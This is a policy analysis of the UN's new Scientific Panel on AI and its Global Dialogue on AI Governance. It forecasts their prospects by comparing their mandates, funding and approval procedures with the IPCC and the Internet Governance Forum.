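# What earlier UN summit bodies predict for the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

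## The two UN bodies on AI and the possible outcomes

On 26 August 2025, the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, set up two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) with resolution 79/325 (the founding resolution). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who review existing research and report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of at most two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Both bodies started work in 2026. Neither has any power to regulate, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel.

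It is hard to tell in their first year whether bodies like these will matter, so it makes sense to look at the record of older ones. Two of the older bodies show the range of possible outcomes.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The IPCC assesses climate research for governments. According to *Climate change assessments*, a review of the IPCC's procedures, those governments agree on the scope of each assessment, nominate authors, elect the scientific leaders and approve the summaries.

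The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly UN conference on internet policy, open to governments and anyone else with a stake in the internet. Governments agreed to create it at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005. Under the summit text in IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF*, its task is to discuss policy, and it cannot bind anyone.

### From advisory group to resolution

Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months from 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, whom the UN chose from more than 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body argued for new institutions largely because the existing ones left out many countries. It looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI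 principles and the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

Two of the group's seven recommendations led to the Panel and the Dialogue. The group wanted a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. It also wanted a policy dialogue twice a year, where states would compare their approaches, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily share serious AI incidents. It named the IPCC and the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) as precedents for the panel, and suggested that the link between panel and dialogue would be comparable to the one between the IPCC and the UN's climate conferences. That comparison overstated the role of the proposed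 dialogue, which would only have been a forum for discussion, whereas the climate conference is a meeting of the parties to a treaty and takes decisions.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI released its final report on 19 September 2024, according to *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Three days later, at the Summit of the Future in New York, governments adopted the Pact for the Future without a vote, with the Global Digital Compact (the Compact) as an annex, according to the UN General Assembly's record, *The Pact for the Future* (2024). That was too late for the final report to have shaped the agreed text, so any influence the group had on the Compact must have come earlier, through its interim report of December 2023 and its consultations.

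States agreed less than the lack of a vote suggests. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states had objected to the Compact under the silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a state objects by a deadline. Russia and several allies tried to amend the Pact on the day it was adopted.

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* contains only short commitments on AI bodies. Governments decided to establish a scientific panel and start a global dialogue. They limited the whole Compact to "the non-military domain" and promised to review it in 2027. Costa Rica and Spain led a separate negotiation on the working terms of both bodies. It began with a first consultation on 17 January 2025, the earliest date in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. A first full draft followed in March, and after four revisions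 the terms were adopted by consensus in August.

### The final terms

In the UN General Assembly's twelve-paragraph founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments kept the outline of the Advisory Body's proposal, including the annual report, but cut the dialogue from two meetings a year to one. They replaced the quarterly digests with thematic briefs, short papers that the Panel issues when it thinks them necessary, and removed incident-sharing.

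The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity, so a member who works for a ministry or a company does not speak for it. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Governments may suggest candidates, and the Secretary-General must give them "due consideration", but no government has a reserved seat. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Nominees must disclose conflicts of interest and, if appointed, keep disclosing them. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

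Each year the Panel must give governments a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, which can describe what research has found about a risk or a policy but cannot recommend a choice. The Panel synthesises existing studies and has no mandate to do its own research. It presents the report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs may also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and "hear views" there.

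Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies. That limit will be awkward to apply in some fields. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software is equally useful to criminals and armies, but the Panel can presumably assess its use only by criminals, not by armies.

The Panel's most consequential gap is that it has no plenary, a meeting of all member governments that sets a body's rules and accepts its reports. The IPCC has one, as does its counterpart for biodiversity, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to have some way to guide the Panel, which the global North firmly opposed. The two sides could not agree on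 detailed operating principles, so they settled for a vague text. The Panel's findings are therefore "not subject to UN review or approval", in the words of the United Nations.

The Dialogue meets on the margins of other UN events, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its programme has a segment for ministers and other senior officials, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions on subjects including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not negotiate or adopt the summary, so no state has to endorse it.

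Two paragraphs of the resolution cover funding. In paragraph 10 the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources and mandates", which in UN usage means without a new budget. Oweke adds that governments did not want to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on staff from across the UN system. In practice that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. In paragraph 11 the Assembly encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, and requires that these contributions be public. The Panel may therefore take money from firms whose products it assesses, with disclosure as the main safeguard.

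Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, as input to the review of the Compact. This deliberately soft wording replaced a negotiated declaration in the previous draft, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). Nobody has defined what form an understanding would take, or what happens if governments reach none.

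Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of both bodies' terms during that review. The resolution sets no end date for either body, and the United Nations describes the Panel as a standing mechanism. The more natural reading is that both continue if the Assembly does nothing, though a government that wanted to close or underfund them could argue that the Assembly must actively confirm their terms.

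### Five tests and three outcomes

We forecast the answers to five narrow questions that anyone can check in public documents, because "Will the Panel become the IPCC for AI?" is too vague to forecast.

Conclusions count as approved here only if a plenary, or the Assembly, formally accepts a report or its summary. Seeking this approval can slow a panel's work. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and notes that its approval sessions have become harder as climate politics has grown more contentious. Governments could hardly agree on every sentence of a full report each year, so moving an annual panel towards the IPCC's model would probably mean slower reports or a very short approved summary.

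Must a decision-making body respond to the Panel's report? The IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) records that in 1990 the General Assembly noted the findings of the first IPCC report and decided to open negotiations on a climate convention. An equivalent for AI would be an Assembly resolution or a treaty body's decision made in response to the Panel's report. A standing duty to respond would be stronger evidence than a single response. Praise at the Dialogue would not count, because the Dialogue does not make decisions.

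Funding for the two bodies would be secure if it came from the UN's regular budget, to which all member states must contribute. Pledges covering several years would be nearly as secure, but one-off gifts would be much less so.

The companies with the most capable models are mainly American and Chinese. Meaningful participation therefore requires both governments to engage at a senior level and leading developers to give the Panel evidence it could not get from published papers. Panel membership alone is a poor measure of participation, because members sit as individuals and do not commit their employers to anything. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at large US technology companies. The US and China also have other venues. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points to the World AI Cooperation Organization,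 founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members under Chinese leadership, and to Pax Silica, a US-led effort to coordinate the AI supply chain.

The evidence on whether the mandate continues will be what the Assembly decides in the Compact review and, later, whether it appoints a second set of Panel members.

| Test | IPCC-like outcome | IGF-like outcome | Terms in the founding resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
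| Who approves the conclusions | Governments, in a plenary | Nobody; organisers write up the talks | The experts approve the Panel's reports; the co-chairs write the Dialogue's summary |
| Must a decision-making body respond | A body with power to decide takes up each major report | No | No; the Panel presents at the Dialogue and hears views in the Assembly |
| Is the money secure | Enough to finish each assessment | Enough to hold a yearly meeting | Existing resources and voluntary gifts |
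| Do the leading states and firms take part | Yes, including in approval | They attend and decide elsewhere | All may attend; none has to |
| Does the mandate continue | Yes, with no recurring fight over renewal | Yes, after repeated reviews | The Assembly may decide in the 2027 review |

The tests of approval and response distinguish the IPCC from the IGF. Money and renewal mostly distinguish bodies that survive from those that close. They do not distinguish the IPCC from the IGF, since both have relied largely on voluntary contributions and both still exist. Participation affects whether a surviving body is worth much.

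On the first two tests, the founding resolution already describes something closer to the IGF, and only a new decision by governments could change that. But many possible outcomes resemble neither precedent, and three of them need their own definitions.

One possible outcome is that a body lapses. This happens if the Assembly ends its mandate, or if a full year passes in which the Panel issues no annual report or the Dialogue holds no meeting. A lapse through inactivity is more likely to go unnoticed, because nobody has to announce it.

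In another possible outcome, the Panel becomes a respected expert body that governments never formally approve. It stays as independent as it is now, and officials still use its work. Evidence of this outcome would be Assembly resolutions, national legislation or regulators' decisions that cite Panel findings by name as grounds for what they contain. A passing welcome in a preamble would not count because it is too easy to give.

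A third possible outcome is that the forum grows into a negotiation. The Dialogue would meet this description if governments, in its meetings or in the consultations around them, bargained over a text, adopted it, and gave themselves a mandate to negotiate further. The earliest opportunity for this is the common understandings of 2027. A list that the co-chairs compile on their own authority would not count.

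The Panel and the Dialogue can also have different outcomes, even though one resolution created both, so any forecast has to score them separately. The Panel could be well used while few ministers attend the Dialogue, or the Dialogue could continue after the Panel has run out of money.

### Why a precedent's origin matters

Precedents for the two bodies come from three kinds of parent:

- UN summits produced the IGF in 2005 and, in the 2030 Agenda of 2015, the Multi-stakeholder Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals (the STI Forum).
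- The General Assembly created UNSCEAR in 1955. UN organisations founded the IPCC in 1988, and the UN Environment Programme convened the talks from which IPBES emerged in 2012.
- The AI summits, a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, produced the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is now also a co-chair of the Panel.

Unlike the IPCC, the Panel and the Dialogue belong with the summit-created bodies, because governments agreed to create them in a summit's outcome document, even though a later resolution set their terms. The distinction matters because a summit's agreement to create a body is weaker evidence of demand for its work. At a summit, governments bargain over dozens of subjects in one document against a deadline, and a new forum is often something everyone can accept when they cannot agree on anything stronger.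 BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's paragraph 72 and the forum that could not decide* describes how governments in Tunis kept the forum separate from rival proposals for bodies that would have overseen internet policy. By contrast, an organisation that founds a scientific panel within its own field usually has staff to run it and some idea of who will use the results.

Bodies created by a summit are also subject to the summit's review schedule. The IGF had a time-bound mandate that was renewed in 2010 and 2015 before governments made it a permanent UN forum in December 2025, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The Panel and the Dialogue have their first such review two years after their creation.

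The hosts of an AI summit choose whom to invite, so they can quickly bring together the leading companies and a few capable governments. The countries left out have no standing there, which is Schoemaker's main argument for keeping a venue that includes every country.

These cases do not show that a body's origin determines whether it succeeds. Each group has few cases, and they also differ in subject, decade and design, so no one can cleanly isolate the effect of any single factor. The IPCC is useful for seeing how government approval works and what its drawbacks are, but it is a poor case for estimating the odds of success, because a different kind of body created it and people remember it for having succeeded.

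### The timetable to 2029

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026. On 3 March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

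The dates still to come are these:

- 1 January 2027: a new Secretary-General takes office and inherits responsibility for the secretariat.
- 3–4 May 2027: the second Dialogue meets in New York, back-to-back with the STI Forum. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as co-chairs, and the Panel's next annual report is to inform the meeting.
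- September 2027: the General Assembly opens its 82nd session. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts the Compact review in that month.
- 2028: the third Dialogue falls to Geneva if the alternation holds. The Pact for the Future has its own review in September, according to the Global Governance Innovation Network's *Taking Forward the Pact for the Future*.
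- Early 2029: the three-year terms of the first 40 Panel members end.

The 2027 review might not produce a clear verdict. The founding resolution ties the decision on continuation to the 82nd session, which runs until September 2028, so that decision may come late or not at all. The scope of the review is also undecided. Schoemaker notes that co-facilitators appointed by the President of the General Assembly run the process. They could limit it to the Compact's own paragraphs or widen it to the many other arrangements for governing AI.

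The 2029 date has had less attention than the 2027 one but may be harder for the Panel. All 40 members' terms end then, and the resolution does not provide for extending them. Paragraph 12 seems to let the Panel continue in 2027 without any action by governments, but in 2029 the Secretary-General will have to propose 40 names and the Assembly will have to appoint them.

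## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) created the IPCC, and the General Assembly endorsed their decision in 1988. The IPCC did not come out of a summit, which weakens the usual comparison with the AI Panel. WMO and UNEP had also sponsored climate assessments for years, and they had the support of a powerful government with its own reasons for wanting governments in charge.

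### From six experts to 195 governments

A small, largely forgotten panel of independent experts preceded the IPCC. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, traces it to a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria. Scientists attending in a personal capacity agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions responded in 1986 by creating the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with two members nominated by each organisation. Bert Bolin, one of the six and later the first chair of the IPCC, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". A foundation grant paid for two workshops in 1987, which led to a proposal to limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala considers choosing such a limit a value judgement that scientists were not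 qualified to make. The group last met in 1990.

The push for something more official came largely from the US government, whose agencies disagreed about climate change. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency had warned that the consequences could be catastrophic, while the National Research Council had advised waiting. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it, according to Skodvin's *Origin and Design*. When UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wrote to the US Secretary of State asking for action, the agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. WMO's Executive Council used the same phrase in its 1987 resolution.

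Skodvin thinks the US probably wanted control over any discussion of cutting emissions. No political body for such talks existed in 1988, so they took place inside the IPCC, in a US-chaired working group on response strategies. The US reportedly used that position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. If the US aimed to contain the issue, it failed. Michael Oppenheimer, who ran the atmosphere programme at the Environmental Defense Fund in the 1980s, later attributed the IPCC's existence partly to a miscalculation by the Reagan administration.

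Bolin had a different argument for involving governments. He told a sceptical colleague that many countries did not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers had taken no part. The UN's advisory body on AI made a similar case about the 118 countries missing from the main AI initiatives. But Bolin's argument applied to policymakers as well as scientists, and the AI Panel is made up only of individual experts.

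The AI Panel is therefore closer in form to the 1986 group than to the IPCC. It has much better standing than that group, because the General Assembly appointed its members and they come from many more countries. But it shares the older group's main weakness. Its reports can appear without any government having to act, so governments have no particular reason to read them.

### How a report gets written and approved

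The IPCC's plenary of 195 governments decides what to produce and elects a bureau of experts to lead the work. In the seventh assessment, which began in July 2023, three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of limiting it. Each group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

Scoping comes next and gives governments their first real control over the content, because authors have to write to an outline that the plenary has approved. For the seventh assessment, governments agreed the three outlines in Hangzhou in February 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026), and only then could the nomination of authors begin. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors, who work as volunteers. The co-chairs choose among the nominees in consultation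 with the rest of the bureau, and have to balance regions, genders, scientific views and previous IPCC experience.

IPCC drafts go through three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments, and finally by governments alone. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a study for the planners of a similar panel on antimicrobial resistance, treats the governments' comments as more than a check on quality. A ministry that has to comment on a draft must find people who understand it, and often has to consult other ministries.

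Line-by-line approval comes at the end and covers only the summary for policymakers, the short document that most officials will read. Delegates spend about five days on it, with the co-chairs presiding and the authors answering objections. Delegates may question whether a sentence is clear, overstates the certainty of a finding or amounts to a recommendation. Approval requires consensus, and where delegates cannot reach it, a government can ask to have its differing view recorded. The plenary then accepts the full report without negotiating its sentences. After all three working groups have finished, the authors combine the findings in a synthesis report, and governments approve its summary line by line as well.

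All 195 governments are formally equal in this procedure, but Hughes and colleagues report that about 120 attend and about 40 participate actively, with Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia among the most active. The IPCC's trust fund pays for delegates from poorer countries to travel, but when a session overruns, some of them have to leave before the end, often when the hardest sentences are not yet agreed.

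This work takes more staff than the IPCC's secretariat of 15. Each working group also has a technical support unit of five to ten people, and the government of the developed-country co-chair usually pays for it.

### The reports and the climate negotiations

The idea of a climate convention predated the IPCC. UNEP had called for one in a 1985 planning document, and the Villach scientists had suggested a task force that could start considering one. When the General Assembly endorsed the IPCC in 1988, it asked for elements that a future convention might include. The General Assembly opened negotiations in response to the IPCC's first report, in 1990, and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change followed in 1992. People who cite the IPCC as a model usually point to the two years between the report and the convention, but other events also pushed governments towards a treaty. An Open Philanthropy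 bibliography on climate governance mentions the discovery of the ozone hole, a small group of activist scientists, and the North American heat wave and drought of 1988.

The best evidence of what the IPCC added comes from Jean Ripert, who chaired the climate convention negotiations. In a conversation that Skodvin quotes, he said that the IPCC's intergovernmental nature was largely responsible for educating many government officials about the problem, which made them more willing to negotiate. The IPCC's working group on response strategies had also let governments discuss the legal and political questions before a negotiating committee existed. Hughes and colleagues consider the IPCC a role model, but they accept that it may not have been the main driver of the convention and credit it with providing shared knowledge. Governments would probably have negotiated a climate treaty in the early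 1990s without the IPCC, but with less-informed delegations and more room to dispute the basic science.

After 1992, the IPCC and climate negotiators influenced each other. Negotiators used IPCC assessments that identified carbon dioxide and methane as gases that needed targets. After governments wrote the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement in 2015, the IPCC published a special report on the subject in 2018.

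Countries that agree on the science may still disagree on policy, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The US had joined the consensus on the IPCC's second assessment in 1995 and signed the protocol in 1998, but President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. No scientific assessment could have settled the main objection of US opponents, which, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US exit from the climate bodies, was that China, India and other large developing countries did not have to cut emissions.

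The IPCC had no formal role in reviewing whether countries were keeping their climate promises until the Paris Agreement, 27 years after the panel was founded. Under the agreement, governments assess their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and IPCC reports are an official input. The sixth assessment informed the first stocktake, which ended in 2023. Judged by whether a decision-making body must respond, the IPCC got one important response within two years of its founding but had no standing arrangement until Paris.

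### Slow reports, softer summaries and uncorrected errors

The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gap between assessments has grown from five years to nine, partly because of the pandemic. An assessment of AI on that schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

Governments also change what the summaries contain. Hughes and colleagues note that delegates have reworded some passages and removed others, and that the media have reported the manoeuvring. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) write in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that one trade-off of the IPCC's design is that government involvement may affect what a summary emphasises or softens.

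The approval of the physical science summary in 1995 is the best-known case. Observers saw members of the Global Climate Coalition, a US industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to slow the session down. Yet governments approved a summary that included the most politically important finding, that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. The IPCC later stopped outside organisations from intervening in line-by-line approval.

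Approval is also a poor way to catch mistakes. The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts falsely claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was in one of the long chapters, which governments do not negotiate. Expert reviewers and the Japanese government had questioned the passage, but the authors did not adequately address their comments. After the error became public, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council's 2010 review, available from the InterAcademy Partnership, credited the process with sustaining a working dialogue between governments and scientists. Governments kept line-by-line approval, and most of the reforms that followed concerned management. The IPCC gained an executive committee that could act between plenaries, a policy on conflicts of interest and a procedure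 for correcting errors.

Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the founding resolution does not contain rules of this kind, so the AI Panel has to write its own. The Panel has one year to find the mistakes in each report, and its thematic briefs get less scrutiny than the reports do.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The IPCC's worst current problem is that its members cannot agree when to publish its three working group reports. They failed to agree at six sessions in a row between January 2024 and October 2026. Many developed countries and small island states want all three reports in time for the second global stocktake, which ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the loudest supporters of a slower schedule, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa.

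Their case has some substance. Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that India's main concern was whether scientists from developing countries could participate meaningfully. Saudi Arabia objected to overlapping reviews that small ministries could not handle. Also, under all four schedules still being considered in Addis Ababa, at least two of the three reports would appear after the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. During the previous cycle, an IPCC task group on aligning the assessments with the stocktakes also ended in deadlock.

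But the four schedules are similar. All of them put the physical science report in April or May 2028, and the last of the three reports would arrive in September 2028 on the fastest schedule and July 2029 on the slowest. Governments have therefore spent nearly three years, by Varadhan's count in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (2026), arguing over about ten months. Reviewers' workload is unlikely to explain all of this. At the Bangkok session in March 2026, Saudi Arabia, with India's support, also demanded that the IPCC delete an annex about a scientific workshop on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly. IPCC chair Jim Skea answered that deletion would make the work less transparent, and moved on without the plenary taking note of the document, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records.

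Skea suspended the Addis Ababa meeting on 16 October without agreement on a timeline or a budget. Governments met again online in December and agreed the 2027 budget, which avoided a halt at the end of the year, but they deferred the timeline to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had said in April that all the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timeline by the end of 2026. If he was right, the failure to agree a timeline has already given the governments that wanted a slower schedule what they wanted.

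This dispute comes partly from the IPCC's success. Governments contest the timing of its reports because the reports feed into a review of what countries have promised, and consensus lets a handful of governments delay the schedule. The AI Panel currently has neither problem, because no plenary has to approve its timetable and nothing binding depends on its findings.

### The US withdrawal

The US helped design the IPCC but has stopped taking part in it. The US missed the Hangzhou session in February 2025, its first absence since 1988, and the Lima session that October. It was absent again in Bangkok in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026).

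On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the IPCC among organisations outside the UN. The IPCC replied the next day that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or WMO, whether or not a government makes an announcement. Governments have no membership to resign, so they withdraw by not attending meetings, making no nominations and contributing no money. A later US government could presumably return by sending a delegation.

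US money is harder to replace than the US seat. Carbon Brief counts about $67 million in US contributions over the IPCC's history, roughly 30% of all voluntary contributions, and none in 2025. NASA also ended its contract to run the support unit for the working group on limiting climate change, which had an American co-chair. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the annual budget at about $9 million and the gap left by the US at about $2 million. Five or six other countries could fill that gap, and others stepped in when the first Trump administration cut its contribution in 2017.

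So far they have not done enough. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in March that the trust fund would run out by 2028 at current rates of income and spending, but Skea told Inside Climate News that there should be enough for the reports planned through 2029 except in some of the worst cases. Either way, the panel has 195 members and a Nobel Peace Prize but is having trouble raising a fairly small sum each year, which suggests that prestige does not protect a panel that depends on voluntary contributions.

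American scientists have mostly stayed. The US government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment, but others nominated American scientists, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at US institutions across the three reports. Universities and philanthropists are helping to pay for their travel. A scientific panel can therefore keep a country's experts after its government leaves. But without that government's approval of the summary, the panel can't later remind its officials that they agreed to every line.

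### Does government approval buy commitment?

Oweke argues that a panel completely isolated from governments risks producing findings that policymakers can ignore, but that too much government involvement damages its credibility. Hughes and colleagues argue more strongly for involvement. They think those who must act on the findings should help to produce them, because officials who comment on drafts and approve the key messages gain expertise and a sense of "ownership". By contrast, the political scientist Peter Haas and a co-author, whom Skodvin quotes, argued that science has more potential influence the more independent it is of policy. In a separate chapter on governments in the IPCC, Hughes reports that Haas has also criticised the IPCC's intergovernmental form for stifling its experts.

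The early history supports involving governments. The advisory group of 1986 and the IPCC worked on the same problem at almost the same time, and Bolin belonged to both. The IPCC, which included governments, shaped a treaty, while the advisory group, which did not, disappeared. This is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, but the IPCC also had more authors, more money and US backing, any of which might explain the result. Ripert's remark is better evidence because he described a mechanism he had watched operate.

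Later events give less support to the idea. The US helped to approve IPCC summaries for three decades and still rejected Kyoto, left the Paris Agreement and then left the IPCC. Saudi Arabia and India are among the most active governments in the plenary, so they should feel more ownership than most, but both have resisted the faster timeline. Approval seems to commit a government to a description of the science, but not to a policy or even to the institution. The evidence for ownership is also limited. Hughes and colleagues draw on long research into the IPCC, but the 14 people who contributed to their roundtables and interviews had all worked in the IPCC or studied it. These people are well placed to describe how officials learn from a review, but they cannot show that the same officials would have learned less from a good report that their governments had never approved.

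The argument that government approval filters the science is sound for individual passages but much weaker for the main conclusions. Governments, including oil exporters, have approved six assessments by consensus, and the wording on human influence strengthened from "discernible" in 1995 to "unequivocal" in 2021. Readers who distrust a summary can consult the full report. Authors may leave out points because they expect a dispute, and the published record would not show it. But the damage that can be documented so far is to the schedule and the budget.

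Some participants in the roundtables, among them the IPCC researcher Kari De Pryck, thought governments might feel enough ownership under a lighter arrangement, in which they would approve the outline and review the drafts but the authors would decide the final text. The AI Panel could try at least the draft review. It sets its own working methods, so it could presumably invite governments to comment without a new General Assembly resolution. With a report due every year, there would be time for one round of comments, and the Panel would have to publish them with its answers to keep its independence credible. Ministries would then have a reason to assign someone to the subject, and no state could block a sentence. A public comment round would also give governments much less influence than the formal channel that the global North rejected.

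### What the AI Panel has and lacks

When the IPCC published its first report, governments were already preparing to negotiate and needed a basis for the talks. This condition matters more than anything else in the table because the AI Panel cannot create it by writing better reports.

| Condition of the IPCC's influence | How the IPCC met it | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Standing with rich and poor countries | General Assembly endorsement; co-chairs from both groups | Has it: the Assembly appointed the members, and the co-chairs come from both groups |
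| No recommendations | Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive reports | Has it: the same rule applies |
| Repeated assessments | Six since 1990 | Has it, for as long as the mandate lasts, and reports far more often |
| Evidence open to outside experts | Mostly published research | Has it in part: companies fund much AI research and control access to their systems |
| Staff and money | A small secretariat, support units that governments fund, and voluntary gifts | Has it in part: UN staff from existing budgets, and voluntary gifts |
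| A major power behind its creation | The US proposed the intergovernmental form and became the largest donor | Lacks it: Costa Rica and Spain led the talks |
| Officials who work on the drafts | Government review and line-by-line approval | Lacks it, but could invite comments |
| A negotiation that needs the findings | Convention talks from 1990; the global stocktake under the Paris Agreement | Lacks it: the common understandings of 2027 are the nearest equivalent |

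## The Internet Governance Forum and the UN science and technology forum

Unlike the IPCC, the IGF came out of a negotiation among governments. They had failed to agree on the main question of who should control the internet's names and addresses, so they set up a forum to continue discussing it, without changing who made the decisions.

### A forum instead of an oversight body

The domain name system is the directory that matches names such as un.org to the numerical addresses of computers. In the early 2000s the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, ran the top level of this directory under a contract with the US government. Other governments objected to the United States having final authority over a system everyone used, and they took the complaint to the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis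 in 2005. According to the Internet Governance Forum's own history, delegates in Geneva had trouble even defining "internet governance".

The Secretary-General then appointed a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG). In its 2005 report, the group held that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, and it offered several models of international oversight. According to BTW Media, none won consensus, and only the idea of a discussion forum survived. CircleID's *Notes from Tunis*, written about half an hour after the deal, described the result as the US and ICANN keeping control for now while discussions continued under the UN.

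The people who already ran the internet had opposed even this forum. Willie Currie, in an article by the civil society network APC, recalled that the US, business and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open technical standards, were against it from the first day. He credited the forum largely to civil society. Its opponents presumably accepted it because every other proposal would have been worse for them. The Internet Society and its foundation have since given the IGF about $1.4 million.

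Governments wrote the compromise into the Tunis Agenda, the outcome document of the World Summit on the Information Society. Paragraph 72 gives the IGF twelve broad tasks. It may discuss "issues that do not fall within the scope of any existing body", identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". But paragraph 77 gives it "no oversight function" and makes it a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". A writer on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice said at the time that this limited the forum to "blowing hot air", and that everyone could declare victory even though nothing had changed.

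Governments that wanted more than discussion were promised a second process, called "enhanced cooperation", which was to start in early 2006 and let all governments deal with international internet policy on an equal footing. Twenty years later, they still disagree about what the term means. Two working groups tried to define it, and the second ended in 2018 without agreed recommendations. The IGF itself has never become a place where governments negotiate, even though it has had two decades and many governments were dissatisfied. This is fairly strong evidence against expecting the Dialogue to grow into a negotiation by itself.

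### How the IGF works

The Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group of 40 people from governments, companies, civil society, universities and the technical community to advise on the programme, and normally replaces a third of them each year. The group organises the main sessions, but most of the programme consists of workshops proposed by participants. Anyone can attend free of charge, in person or online. A meeting usually lasts a week, and the host government pays most of its costs.

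The meeting's chair writes a summary. Since 2017 the organisers have also published "messages", short points drawn from the session reports. Nobody votes on these texts or has to respond to them. The IGF adopts no resolutions, so it has made little use of its permission to make recommendations.

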